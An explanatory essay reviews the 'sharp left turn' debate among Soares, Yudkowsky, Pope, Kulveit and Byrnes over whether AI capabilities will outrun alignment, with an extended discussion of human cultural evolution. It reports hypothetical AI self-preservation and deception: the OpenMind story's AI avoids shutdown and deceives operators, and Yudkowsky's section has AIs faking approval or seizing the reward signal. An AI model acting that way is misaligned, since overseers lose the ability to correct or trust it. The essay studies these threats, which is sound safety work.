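# The "sharp left turn" debate: Steven Byrnes's review and Jan Kulveit's argument about culture

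## What Nate Soares claimed, and who answered him

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* is an essay that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes posted on the web forum LessWrong on 28 January 2025. It reviews a dispute over Nate Soares's 2022 prediction of a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities will spread far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. Jan Kulveit, who is sometimes wrongly credited with the review, wrote a shorter post in 2023, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Byrnes mentions that post only in a footnote, where he says it confused him.

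Soares works with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Byrnes is a physicist by training and now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. According to the Foresight Institute, he works at the intersection of neuroscience and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as broadly competent as a human. Kulveit also has a doctorate in physics. According to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, he co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) research group after a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. ACS is based at Charles University in Prague, whose Center for Theoretical Study lists him as coordinator of its AI research. Quintin Pope, the fourth main participant, is the best-known critic of Soares's prediction and bases his arguments on how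 machine learning works in practice.

### The argument

Soares claims that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, which is the match between what it is motivated to do and what its makers want it to do. He means that in situations unlike those in its training, the AI's skills can keep working even when its motives no longer match what its makers want.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) begins by guessing that at some point a team will get an AI that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, to a degree that lets it threaten the whole world more or less by itself. Nobody needs to have trained it for its most skilled feats. He points out that humans reached the moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

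In Soares's account, skills can generalize this far because many kinds of training teach the same lessons. An AI learning to win strategy games and one learning to repair software both benefit from noticing false beliefs and planning several steps ahead. Soares compares these lessons to arithmetic, whose few simple laws apply to every pile of apples. He calls the result an "attractor well": very different sorts of training pull a system towards the same general competence. Even a little progress towards that competence can make a system formidable. Humans, for example, reason badly by any absolute standard but still outclass chimpanzees at an enormous range of tasks.

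The well leaves only the system's goal open, and Soares calls this goal the well's free parameter. Accurate thinking is as useful for starting an epidemic as for curing a disease, so pressure towards accurate thinking doesn't push an agent towards either goal. Soares sees no second well that would draw an AI's goals towards human wishes.

Soares expects competence to wear away good motives, which is a stronger claim than that they might fail to survive. A capable agent has an instrumental incentive to avoid being switched off, because it can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Its makers may have trained it to be corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it, redirect it or shut it down. That habit can persist in a weak system because the system has no line of reasoning that opposes it. A strong system can reason soundly towards its own goal, and Soares expects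 this reasoning to override the habit, much as learning arithmetic clears away a child's earlier mistakes in addition.

Soares's argument depends mostly on this last step, which the first commenter under the post questioned. Even if accurate thinking has a common structure, and the coherent pursuit of goals, including resistance to shutdown, has one too, the commenter asked why an AI shouldn't acquire something close to the first long before the second. The commenter compared this to physics, where matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, but learning to control large amounts of energy didn't let anyone make large amounts of matter, because even a little matter takes so much energy to make. Soares doesn't estimate in the post how large the corresponding gap would be for minds. If it is wide, people could get a great deal of superhuman science out of AI systems before those systems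 began to resist them.

### OpenMind

Soares illustrates the idea with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds. It has little trouble getting them to pursue objectives its operators describe in plain English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that they will accept shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that they will leave the world largely undisturbed. Then it trains them on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and they learn the correct answers as easily as they learn anything else. The staff conclude that the people at MIRI were worrying about nothing.

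Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn, and Soares describes what happens to two of OpenMind's training techniques that had seemed equally successful beforehand. The first had taught the system to stop persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely. This made its thinking more accurate, and the effect lasts in the new circumstances. The second had taught the system to permit shutdown, and it stops working. The AI starts to avoid being switched off and deceives its operators when deception is useful.

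All of OpenMind's encouraging results in the story came before the turn, and Soares thinks such results are weak evidence about what happens after it. He thinks the same of real language models, which already answered moral questions about as well as other questions when he wrote. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason in this to think that a chimpanzee with an enhanced mind would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understood what hunger was for. Soares concedes it is inconvenient that reassuring evidence gathered before the turn counts for little.

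### Apes, hunger and contraception

OpenMind is a made-up company, so it only illustrates the prediction. Soares relies on human evolution for evidence. Over a very long time, natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success at passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. These ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness and could not have understood it. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings those drives produced offspring.

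Humans can understand inclusive genetic fitness. They could now eat and mate on the basis of calculations about it, and Soares observes that they do nothing of the kind. They invented condoms. They go on enjoying good food for its own sake and would fight anyone who tried to replace the enjoyment with a calculation. Clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, he adds in a footnote, but they feel no similar urge to rewire themselves so as to eat only for the sake of reproduction. In the analogy, natural selection stands for the training process and the ape's drives stand for the good behaviour that OpenMind admired. (Whether humans have in fact departed so far from evolution's "aim" is itself in dispute.)

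Soares also uses this history to support his claim about a jump in abilities. Some people tell him that no single AI could take over the world, because a larger actor such as a government would already have a slightly weaker AI to hold it in check. He answers that in the one real case of developing intelligence, a new species departed sharply from earlier trends. With machines, humans fly much faster and higher than other animals and carry much heavier cargo. He then lists the usual replies: that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser, that humans were not so far above the trend, or that the decisive thing was the invention of culture, and an AI that grows up inside an existing culture cannot gain the same advantage over it. He declines to argue with any of them, writing that failing to believe in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it.

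That response is weak where the argument needs a strong one, and the reply about culture is close to the one Pope developed at length a year later. The first commenter noted that any method that succeeds in aligning AI will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so we can't tell promising methods from hopeless ones from the human example alone. Another commenter suggested one such difference. Natural selection acts directly on behaviour, whereas some AI designs learn a model of the world, learn what to value, and then compute a plan from the two. The commenter thought this separation would help alignment carry over, though not by nearly enough. Soares himself allows that people who foresee the problem can adjust their training methods and so have a better chance than natural selection had.

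### "Reality hits back"

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, supports the same conclusion with an argument about how a learner's mistakes get corrected, which relies less on the comparison with apes. If a system holds a false belief, it makes wrong predictions, and "reality hits back". Training then adjusts the system to reduce the error, and because true beliefs fit together, this tends to improve its other predictions too. The same pressure also corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs. Factual questions have close to a single right answer, so a simple training process can push very different systems towards it.

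A wrong goal doesn't get corrected this way. Suppose a system wants something that matches its makers' wishes in every situation they test but differs from them elsewhere. Its predictions can all be correct and its plans can all work, so it will never learn from the facts that its goal is wrong.

An obvious answer is that people can correct an AI's aims by rewarding good conduct and penalising bad. Yudkowsky argues in his list that human approval is an unreliable measure of whether an action was good, because an AI can also earn it by deceiving people or seizing control of the reward signal. People also make systematic errors, and an AI that learns to satisfy its judges perfectly learns to do what they approve of by mistake. This seems to me the firmest part of the pessimists' case, since anyone can check that experiments expose false theories but not bad aims. How much follows from it depends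 on how well human feedback can correct bad aims instead, and the optimists think it can do so rather well.

Yudkowsky is, if anything, more pessimistic than Soares about corrigibility. He reports that MIRI researchers looked for a consistent formal description of an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to get itself switched off, and never found one. He writes that training a capable system to accept being switched off is like teaching a machine that understands addition to make an exception and answer that 222 plus 222 is 555. The exception may hold on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on problems very different from those in training.

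Soares and Yudkowsky differ slightly on timing. In Soares's account, alignment fails at the same time as capability leaps. Yudkowsky describes a long delay in human history. Farming came about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year ascent and did not break the link between human behavior and reproductive fitness. That link broke only later, when contraception and many other technologies arrived in a burst. On Yudkowsky's version, an AI could be general for some time and still look well behaved.

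### Two claims

Soares's sharp left turn is about intelligence general enough to be dangerous, the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Readers often take it to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself repeatedly, each version producing the next, but Soares rejects this reading. He says self-improvement is one way the turn could happen but not the only one, since humans overtook the other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains well enough to redesign them.

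His prediction joins two claims that can come apart:

1. Capabilities will jump: at some point an AI's abilities will spread quickly into domains far from its training.
2. Alignment will not follow: the motives that looked good in training will fail when that happens.

Soares's scenario needs both claims to be true. If only the first is true, a very powerful AI arrives abruptly but still has the goals its makers intended. If only the second is true, motives go wrong while abilities grow slowly, so people have a chance to notice the failure in one generation of systems and fix it in the next.

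Later authors differ on these two claims. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, mainly attacks the use of human history to support the first claim, and treats the second as a separate question on which he is also optimistic. His post won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The prize prompted critical replies, including Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) and one from Kulveit, who holds that nobody understands the human case well enough to dismiss it as Pope does. Beren Millidge (2024) argues the reverse of the second claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Byrnes expects some kind of turn and leans towards pessimism about what follows, but he uses the phrase more specifically than Soares did, to mean the arrival of AI that can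 keep learning by itself without limit.

In order of appearance:

- **2022:** Soares predicts the sharp left turn.
- **11 April 2023:** Pope argues that evolution is no evidence for it.
- **2023:** Kulveit disputes Pope's account of human evolution.
- **15 May 2024:** Millidge argues that alignment generalises further than capabilities.
- **28 January 2025:** Byrnes reviews the dispute and takes his own position.

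LessWrong's moderators "curated" Byrnes's review, which is how they mark posts they especially recommend. Byrnes entered it in the site's annual review of posts from 2023 because it responds largely to work from that year.

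## Does human history predict a jump in AI? Quintin Pope and Jan Kulveit

The rise of humans is the only real jump in ability that Soares can point to, so its cause matters a great deal to his argument. Pope accepts that the jump happened, but argues that its cause was specific to biological evolution and that nothing similar exists in AI development.

### Pope's explanation

Pope starts by comparing how fast brains learn with how fast species evolve. An animal's brain learns constantly, while natural selection changes a species' genes only slightly in each generation. He calculates that if a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one evolution makes. In other species, he says, everything the brain has learned is lost when the animal dies, and only the genes reach the next generation.

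Human culture removed this obstacle. People could pass on part of what they had learned, so each generation had better material to learn from than the one before. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns is added to shared knowledge, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Human brains had been improving gradually for a long time, and their learning began to accumulate once culture could store it, so no sudden improvement in brains was needed.

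Before culture, then, the learning power of brains was an overhang, a large unused resource that suddenly becomes available once an obstacle disappears. Pope thinks that humans benefited from an overhang once and that AI training contains nothing like it. To recreate it, a developer would have to let a system learn for billions of steps, delete the result, make one small adjustment to the starting design and begin again. That would be absurdly wasteful, so developers put most of their computing power into training one large model. Researchers have tried much milder versions of learning within learning. One that Pope cites, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

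Labs train each new model from scratch, so they discard the training done on earlier ones. But Pope argues that each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier training would add little. For example, if each model used ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would have used about 11% as much as the newest one.

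He argues that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's jump, and it doesn't apply to AI development, we should leave evolution out of AI forecasts altogether, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode. The explosions might worry other carmakers until they learn that insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps.

Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress. AI systems might do AI research, or seek out new training data that makes them more capable. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. (His reasons for thinking that alignment would survive such a speed-up are a separate argument.)

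### Kulveit's objection

Kulveit disputes the first "if". He places Pope's reading of evolutionary history somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong", because animals already pass on information from their lifetimes in many ways besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, some parents teach, and beavers leave dams behind. Mothers pass on useful microbes, and their hormones affect how their young develop before birth. Offspring can inherit epigenetic changes, which alter how genes work without altering the DNA itself.

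Species have repeatedly evolved ways around the genetic bottleneck, which is a problem for the theory that getting around it set off an explosion. If passing on more learning offered an enormous free gain, some of these species should have taken it, and Kulveit finds it suspicious that the gain was supposedly still there when humans came along. In an earlier comment under Pope's post, he said more bluntly that the theory would predict civilisations in every species whose young learn a lot from their parents.

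Kulveit's main evidence is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform the same action. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex do this. He takes this as a sign that monkeys already had a high-capacity channel for copying their parents.

He suggests instead that culture was a new kind of evolution rather than a wider channel. Ideas and practices spread from brain to brain, and some spread better than others, so they evolve as genes do, only faster. This search runs on many brains at once and continues when any one of them dies. It found fire, language and trade between specialists. Cultural evolution could also have started suddenly. If each person with a virus infects slightly fewer than one other person on average, the disease dies out, but if the number rises slightly above one, there is an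 epidemic. A small change in how readily ideas spread could have had a similarly large effect.

Kulveit allows for other explanations. Fire might have mattered most, because it let humans spend much less energy on digestion, or easier cooperation might have. In a comment under Pope's post, he lists more theories, including that humans needed ever larger brains to outwit each other and that they in effect domesticated themselves by selecting against aggression.

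Studying modern people won't easily reveal the original cause, because humans have evolved genetically for some ten thousand generations, by Kulveit's estimate, since culture began to shape their lives. Human children absorb far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but that ability may be a result of culture. He points out that chihuahuas also differ from modern wolves, and nobody explains this by saying that the chihuahua's ancestors had an overhang of loyalty and harmlessness, because people bred those traits into dogs later.

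Kulveit then imagines a fantasy world to illustrate a possibility Pope hasn't ruled out. In this world, the first piece of culture is a string of 128 bits, and any human ancestor who repeats it exactly can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. These ancestors may have had plenty of capacity for passing on knowledge all along and lacked only the string, so their fitness jumps when somebody stumbles on it. Kulveit argues that we don't know whether real history was more like this or more like Pope's account, so Pope hasn't established the condition his conclusion depends on.

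This leaves a jump in AI possible but doesn't show that one is likely. Kulveit agrees with Pope that people shouldn't draw strong conclusions from human evolution, including about sudden jumps. But he doubts that AI training is free of large overhangs. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether the model has retained it. This tests for lasting memory and bears directly on Byrnes's position.

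### Amount and rate

Pope replied in the comments that the animal channels don't matter because they are already full. Each generation of young animals gets about as much from its parents as the previous generation did. This adds a fixed amount of knowledge but doesn't make knowledge grow faster, whereas human culture passes on more with each generation.

Some invented numbers illustrate his point. Suppose genes add 1 unit of useful information per generation, and parents can also pass up to 100 units of learned information to their young. After 50 generations, genes have added 50 units and parents still pass on 100, for a total of 150. Now suppose each generation adds 100 new learned units and keeps all the old ones. After 50 generations, the total is 5,050 units, 50 from genes and 5,000 from learning.

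Kulveit's string has its effect without any of this growth. If the limit stays at 100 units and one individual in a thousand discovers a one-unit string that replaces something less useful, the total after 50 generations is still 150. But those who know the string leave 1.5 times as many surviving young as the others, and if all their young learn it, half the population has it within about 17 generations. The species is suddenly much fitter, although the channel is no wider. One string produces only one increase in fitness, so to explain centuries of continuing progress, Kulveit needs further discoveries, which he thinks cultural evolution supplies.

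He also denied that animals already use the full capacity of their channels for passing on knowledge. He argued that mirror neurons could probably deliver as much as a young monkey's brain can learn, so monkeys must pass on less than they could. The likelier reason is that the drawbacks of passing on more would have outweighed the benefits. If so, the net benefit of a wider channel was smaller than Pope thinks.

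Kulveit thought the underlying disagreement was about what kind of thing culture is, or its "type signature", a term from programming. Pope treats culture as more and better training data, while Kulveit thinks it may be closer to new software. Old telephone wires could carry far more than voice calls used, so people could suddenly send more over them by plugging a modem into each end. Similarly, he suggested, a group of wild apes might become fitter if someone taught them sign language, without any change to their brains.

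Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, objected that without symbolic language the animal channels can't carry much general knowledge about the world. In his view, civilisation begins when a generation passes on more new knowledge than is lost through death. Kulveit answered that this supported his own case, because language is the kind of innovation that can arrive suddenly and make existing channels more useful. Cannell's suggestion could combine the two accounts, with language as the new software and the growing store of knowledge that Pope describes as its effect. But then Pope would have to show that AI systems can't discover some equivalent of language, which his argument about wasted learning doesn't do.

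In later replies, Pope claims only that the overhang was necessary for the human jump, which may also have required other things, such as not living entirely in water. Kulveit complained that this made the theory harder to refute, and asked whether the energy stored in wood is also an overhang. I think the complaint is fair. Pope was confident about AI because he had identified one particular overhang and could check that AI training lacks it, but nobody can run the same check for unused resources in general.

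One commenter under Pope's post had already suggested that AI systems, which can read most of what humans have written, might suddenly get far more out of it once they pass some threshold of understanding. Another commenter thought the gain would come gradually if developers used each generation of models to filter or write training data for the next.

### What the science of culture supports

*Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and parents' effects on their young. It concludes that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, which supports Kulveit. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of leafcutter ants. A new queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, and after millions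 of years of this, the colonies' fungus is genetically different from wild fungus.

But Thomas Morgan, the paper's first author, also says that these animal systems eventually run into constraints and stop developing, while human culture "just keeps going". That is close to Pope's reply about full channels, but Morgan's explanation for the difference is less helpful to Pope. Morgan suggests that animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions, or goals within goals, such as those involved in making his sons' breakfast. A wider channel would be of little use to an animal that can't form such plans. If this hypothesis is right, the decisive change was in how individuals think, which is closer to Soares's view than Pope or Kulveit would probably like.

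Researchers still disagree about how much culture animals accumulate. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that bighorn sheep that people had moved into areas without herds didn't migrate at first. Over decades and generations, their migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching fresh grazing. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, writes that the proposed animal cases typically lack the sustained increases in complexity found in human culture. He thinks part of the dispute may come from the lack of a clear definition of cumulative culture. Nichols, in *Cultural evolution*, writes that specialists also worry about their field's inconsistent use of terms such as "culture" and "social learning". These concerns give some support to Kulveit's claim that we don't understand culture well enough.

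His doubt that a large free gain would have gone untaken is less well supported. In *Conditions that favour cumulative cultural evolution*, Denton, Ram and Feldman (2023) used mathematical models to ask why cumulative culture is so rare when it seems so useful. In their models, a population's average skill rises less if cumulative culture is absent at the start than if it is already present. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a tournament of learning strategies in which those that tried to improve on what they copied generally did poorly when others had done little refining before them. A large gain can therefore go untaken for a long time because the first steps towards it bring no advantage. This makes Pope's overhang more plausible. It also suggests that humans had to cross a threshold, which fits Kulveit's comparison to an epidemic.

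Laboratory experiments give some support to Pope's point about transmission. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that groups are more likely to accumulate improvements when their members can use teaching or language. The review also notes that people can improve a design over several rounds without understanding why it works, as long as they copy the successful versions. Pope says little about how people select good ideas, and Byrnes also criticises this omission. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) distinguishes refining a technique that relies on a known natural effect, such as making a better bow, from using a new one, as with fire. He attributes the open-endedness of human culture to the second process, and this resembles Kulveit's picture of a search that keeps finding new sources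 of advantage.

### A slow start with no clear first cause

The archaeological record doesn't show a sudden beginning, except by the standards of biological evolution. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, found that stone tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed how people would have had to teach 103 practices from the Palaeolithic, the long period before farming. New practices and more elaborate ways of teaching developed together. They infer that people could explain things openly, perhaps with both gestures and speech, at least 600,000 years ago, and that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

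Human hands are a better example of Kulveit's problem than chihuahuas. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) discusses a small projection on a palm bone that steadies the hand during forceful gripping. It appears in a fossil from 1.42 million years ago, about 400,000 years after the estimated origin of large hand-axes. The projection may have evolved earlier and made the tools possible, or using the tools may have favoured people who had it. Key calls this a "chicken and egg" problem that will be hard to resolve with present evidence. Since stone tools go back 3.3 million years, genes and culture have been changing each other for more than 100,000 generations, far longer than Kulveit supposed.

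The historical record also gives little support to the magic string idea. One commenter under Kulveit's post pointed out that farming began independently in six places and is a better candidate for humanity's sharp turn than the appearance of *Homo sapiens*. If six separate populations made the same discovery, it probably depended more on conditions they shared than on one improbable accident.

The evidence from mirror neurons has held up worst. Arbib and Cuccio (2026), in *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, point out that monkeys have these cells but hardly imitate, so the cells can't support imitation by themselves. An animal also can't have mirror neurons for an action it hasn't learned. Some of the cells in monkeys respond to the sound of tearing paper, which monkey brains didn't evolve to do, so they must acquire their roles through learning. *What Happened to Mirror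 Neurons?* reports strong evidence that human brain areas containing mirror neurons help people copy body movements, but these areas don't seem to help people interpret others' intentions. Kulveit's 10% figure therefore can't show how much monkeys could learn from their parents. He loses his best evidence that the channel was already wide, although his other examples of animal inheritance are unaffected.

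### Whether the human case still counts

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* adds an argument that doesn't depend on the details of prehistory. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and humans consciously pursued genetic fitness, forecasters would surely have found this reassuring about AI. What actually happened must therefore be at least slightly worrying.

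Pope replied that Soares's argument works only if the human jump was likely with general causes of such jumps and unlikely without them. He thinks it was almost certain either way, because culture was bound to make use of all that wasted learning, so the jump isn't evidence for or against such causes.

The reasoning is sound, but it works only for someone who is already confident in Pope's explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that general causes start with a 50% chance of existing, and that the human jump was certain if they do. Their chance stays at 50% if the jump was also certain without them, but rises to about 67% if the jump had only a 50% chance without them. Kulveit's objections are good reasons not to assume the jump was certain without general causes, as Pope's argument requires. Human history therefore remains some evidence for a jump in AI, though much weaker evidence than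 Soares takes it to be.

Mowshowitz also disputes Pope's second "if", that the human mechanism doesn't apply to AI. He thinks AI systems that do AI research or look for their own training data are much like people who prepare lessons for their children, which is how Pope says humans made their jump. Pope grants a vague similarity but expects a smaller effect. Mowshowitz replies that AIs as good at research as humans, working faster and in many copies, could speed up progress by orders of magnitude even if they took over the work one role at a time. Pope thinks forecasters should judge such possibilities mainly from what they observe in AI development, and that prehistory is of little help.

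## Steven Byrnes's position: the turn comes when AI can learn on its own

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He still thinks human history matters, because people with roughly today's brains went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over the last 100,000 years without anyone from outside giving them better brains or new lessons. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* is mostly about what would happen if AI systems could do the same.

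### Generating, selecting and building

Byrnes's main example of autonomous learning is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They could continue indefinitely and get far beyond what they were taught.

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, also got better the longer it trained. It had a built-in chess simulator that could detect checkmate, so it could always find out which positions were good. Proof assistants such as Lean can provide this feedback in mathematics. An AI proposes formal proofs, Lean checks every step, and the AI learns from the proofs that pass. Researchers were already building such systems when Byrnes wrote.

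But people built mathematics without proof assistants. Byrnes credits this to discernment, the ability to judge without an outside test whether an idea makes sense. He takes the word from a LessWrong writer, JonahS, who distinguishes it from quickness. Alexander Grothendieck felt like "a dumb ox" beside colleagues who picked up new ideas at once, yet he rebuilt a large part of modern mathematics almost alone. Discernment also improves with use. People who think about mathematics for years get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important, even though nobody gives them the answers.

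This matters because most subjects have nothing like Lean. No program can check with certainty whether a claim in economics is true, or whether a military strategy or a plan for making AI safe will work, but people use the same general judgement to assess all of them.

Byrnes describes open-ended progress as a loop with three parts:

1. Generation: somebody comes up with new ideas and passes them on.
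2. Selection: the good ideas survive and the bad ones don't.
3. Accumulation: people build new ideas on the ones that survived, without limit.

Natural selection runs this loop on genes, and science runs it on ideas. An AI that does only the first part can still be very useful if a person picks out the good results, because it can absorb what people know and add a little. Without that person, nonsense piles up, as when misleading AI-generated pictures flooded search results. Byrnes thinks a group of AIs that does all three parts could go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge is beyond that of ancient Egypt. He calls the arrival of such AI the sharp left turn.

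### Two criticisms of Pope

Pope attributes the human jump to how much learning people pass on, and calls humans a "massive outlier" in this respect. Language models already take in huge amounts of human knowledge, so by his account they already have this benefit and no comparable jump remains. Byrnes objects that Pope has described only the first part of the loop, because the volume of ideas passed on doesn't explain how people discard the bad ones and keep building on the rest.

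Pope does discuss selection. Byrnes quotes him explaining that a system can teach itself a subject by making many attempts, scoring them and training on the best, provided it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. Byrnes thinks this is right but leaves out the way human judgement itself improves.

His other criticism concerns data. Pope suggests that an AI might advance quickly in bioengineering by gathering and analysing new biological data much faster than people do. Byrnes takes this to imply that we could measure an AI's lead over human knowledge by counting its laboratory datasets and training runs, which he calls "complete nonsense". He says we can judge an idea by collecting new evidence or by discernment, which means asking whether the idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what is already known. Natural selection uses only evidence, mathematicians with pen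 and paper use only discernment, and most research needs both.

Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Researchers need some understanding to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret the results. In any science, some people have made far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of data. In neuroscience, his own field, the data he needs is often already in published papers, but nobody has analysed it well.

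He also considers the cynical reply that human discernment may not be worth much, since the subjects without outside tests, such as moral philosophy, are the ones that have made little progress in fifty years. Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks it is much too strong. A commenter offered religion as a better example, since the best predictor of a person's religion is the one they were born into. Byrnes concedes in a footnote that scientific communities need evidence to defeat bad ideas, and that bad philosophers, whose ideas face no such test, can rise and hire others like them. An AI that relied mostly on discernment could go wrong in the same way, by accumulating ideas that only seem to fit together. This would be a bigger problem in philosophy than in engineering, where a bad design soon fails.

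### The story of Ev

Soares compares evolution to AI training, but Byrnes compares the genome to the code that programmers write for a training run. In his analogy, a person's lifetime of learning is like the training run, and the adult is like the trained model. Evolution is at most like an automated search for good values of a few settings in the code.

Byrnes illustrates the comparison with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have about as much inclusive genetic fitness as possible, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, so that, for example, injuries hurt and sweet food is pleasant when they are hungry. She tries out groups of them in Africa and adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone until 2025.

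Ev could hardly have foreseen some of what she finds. People care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. They dislike some of the drives she gave them and alter them, using Ozempic for hunger, Adderall for attention and hormonal birth control for reproduction. Their taste for sweetness has led them to make ice cream, and their urge to explore now leads them to stay indoors and play video games. Nobody wants genetic fitness for its own sake. If they did, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. That was already true when Ev left, but it mattered much less while people had little power to change their surroundings.

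| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev | The programmers who build an AGI |
| The innate drives | What the programmers build in for the AI to find rewarding |
| A lifetime of learning | Training |
| An adult human | The trained AI, which goes on learning |
| 100,000 years without Ev | AIs working things out without people understanding or approving each step |
| Ev's surprise | The programmers' surprise at what the AIs come to want |

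Byrnes calls what happened to the humans a self-generated distribution shift: their own discoveries and inventions put them in circumstances unlike those in which Ev had tested them. He expects the same of any AI that runs the full loop, because every new idea gives it new options. (People could watch their AIs much more closely than Ev watched humans, and he treats this as a serious objection.)

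He also notices that newer inventions such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl stimulate innate drives more directly than what came before them. Byrnes calls this reward hacking, which means satisfying a reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. He thinks cultures drift toward it as their technology improves, though not every individual seeks it, and he says that he himself doesn't want cocaine. One commenter replied that societies notice such problems and correct them, as they did with nicotine. That is a fair answer about human welfare, but it is less reassuring for Ev, because people gave up smoking to protect their health, not to leave more descendants.

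### Did humans depart from evolution's aim?

Soares and Yudkowsky think modern humans show that training for one aim can produce minds that pursue others. Several writers dispute the example. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) argues that evolution gave people particular drives, and Byrnes draws the reply that people still have those drives and act on them. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) and Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) defend evolution's record more directly. As Byrnes summarises them, humans haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may spread through the universe. He grants all this but points out that birth rates in most countries are well below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman.

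Byrnes then declines to say who is right. If future medicine replaced DNA with a better molecule, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about heredity in general or DNA in particular. Either aim would have led her to design the same ancient humans, and since Byrnes made her up, there is no answer to which one she had. He thinks her surprise matters because AI programmers could be surprised too, and unpleasantly.

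This avoids a dispute that nobody can settle, but it weakens the conclusion, because a surprise can be harmless. A commenter pointed out that people avoided pain and injury 100,000 years ago and still do, even though they now have to look out for cars. The commenter argued that if programmers did as well as Ev, their AIs would do strange things but wouldn't kill everyone, because nearly all AI training would strongly discourage killing people.

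The example shows that a strong drive can survive enormous changes in circumstances. But Ev built the aversion to pain into people directly, and she never built in a desire for genetic fitness, which is what she wanted. The commenter's optimism is therefore justified only if programmers can build in what they want, and not just something that produces the right behaviour in tests.

### How sharp a turn?

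Ev has designed other species, such as wasps and trees, and checked on them after 5,000 generations. When they surprised her, the cause was usually external, such as a colder climate. Occasionally a species had changed its own habitat, for instance by digging holes that gradually altered the soil. Humans changed theirs faster and more drastically than any other species she had designed.

Byrnes uses this to answer Pope's argument that the human jump was a one-time event. He thinks that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, she would come back to an even greater shock, because people are still running the loop. His argument therefore depends on whether AI will be able to keep learning without people, not on what started human culture, the question that divides Pope and Kulveit.

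He is less certain how suddenly AI will acquire the loop. The results of a single training run with a better algorithm might keep climbing without stopping. Byrnes would bet on a more gradual transition of perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time.

Joel Burget, a commenter, found gradual progress more reassuring. In *All of Joel Burget's Comments + Replies*, he cited Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. Doubling the accuracy would then take about a million times as much computing power. Burget concluded that capabilities should grow fairly smoothly. He argued that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that align one will probably work on the next, and he would be surprised by a turn that came without warning. He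 made an exception for AI that improves itself, which he wanted banned.

Byrnes answered that he meant improvement like that of humans over 100,000 years, which happened with the same brains and no outside help. Language models, by contrast, had improved because people gave them more layers, new data and new training methods. His definition excludes even AI systems that do AI research, because in his analogy they correspond to early humans breeding cleverer children. Burget replied that he had understood this and found it frightening, but that Byrnes's own account of a gradual transition matched what he expected.

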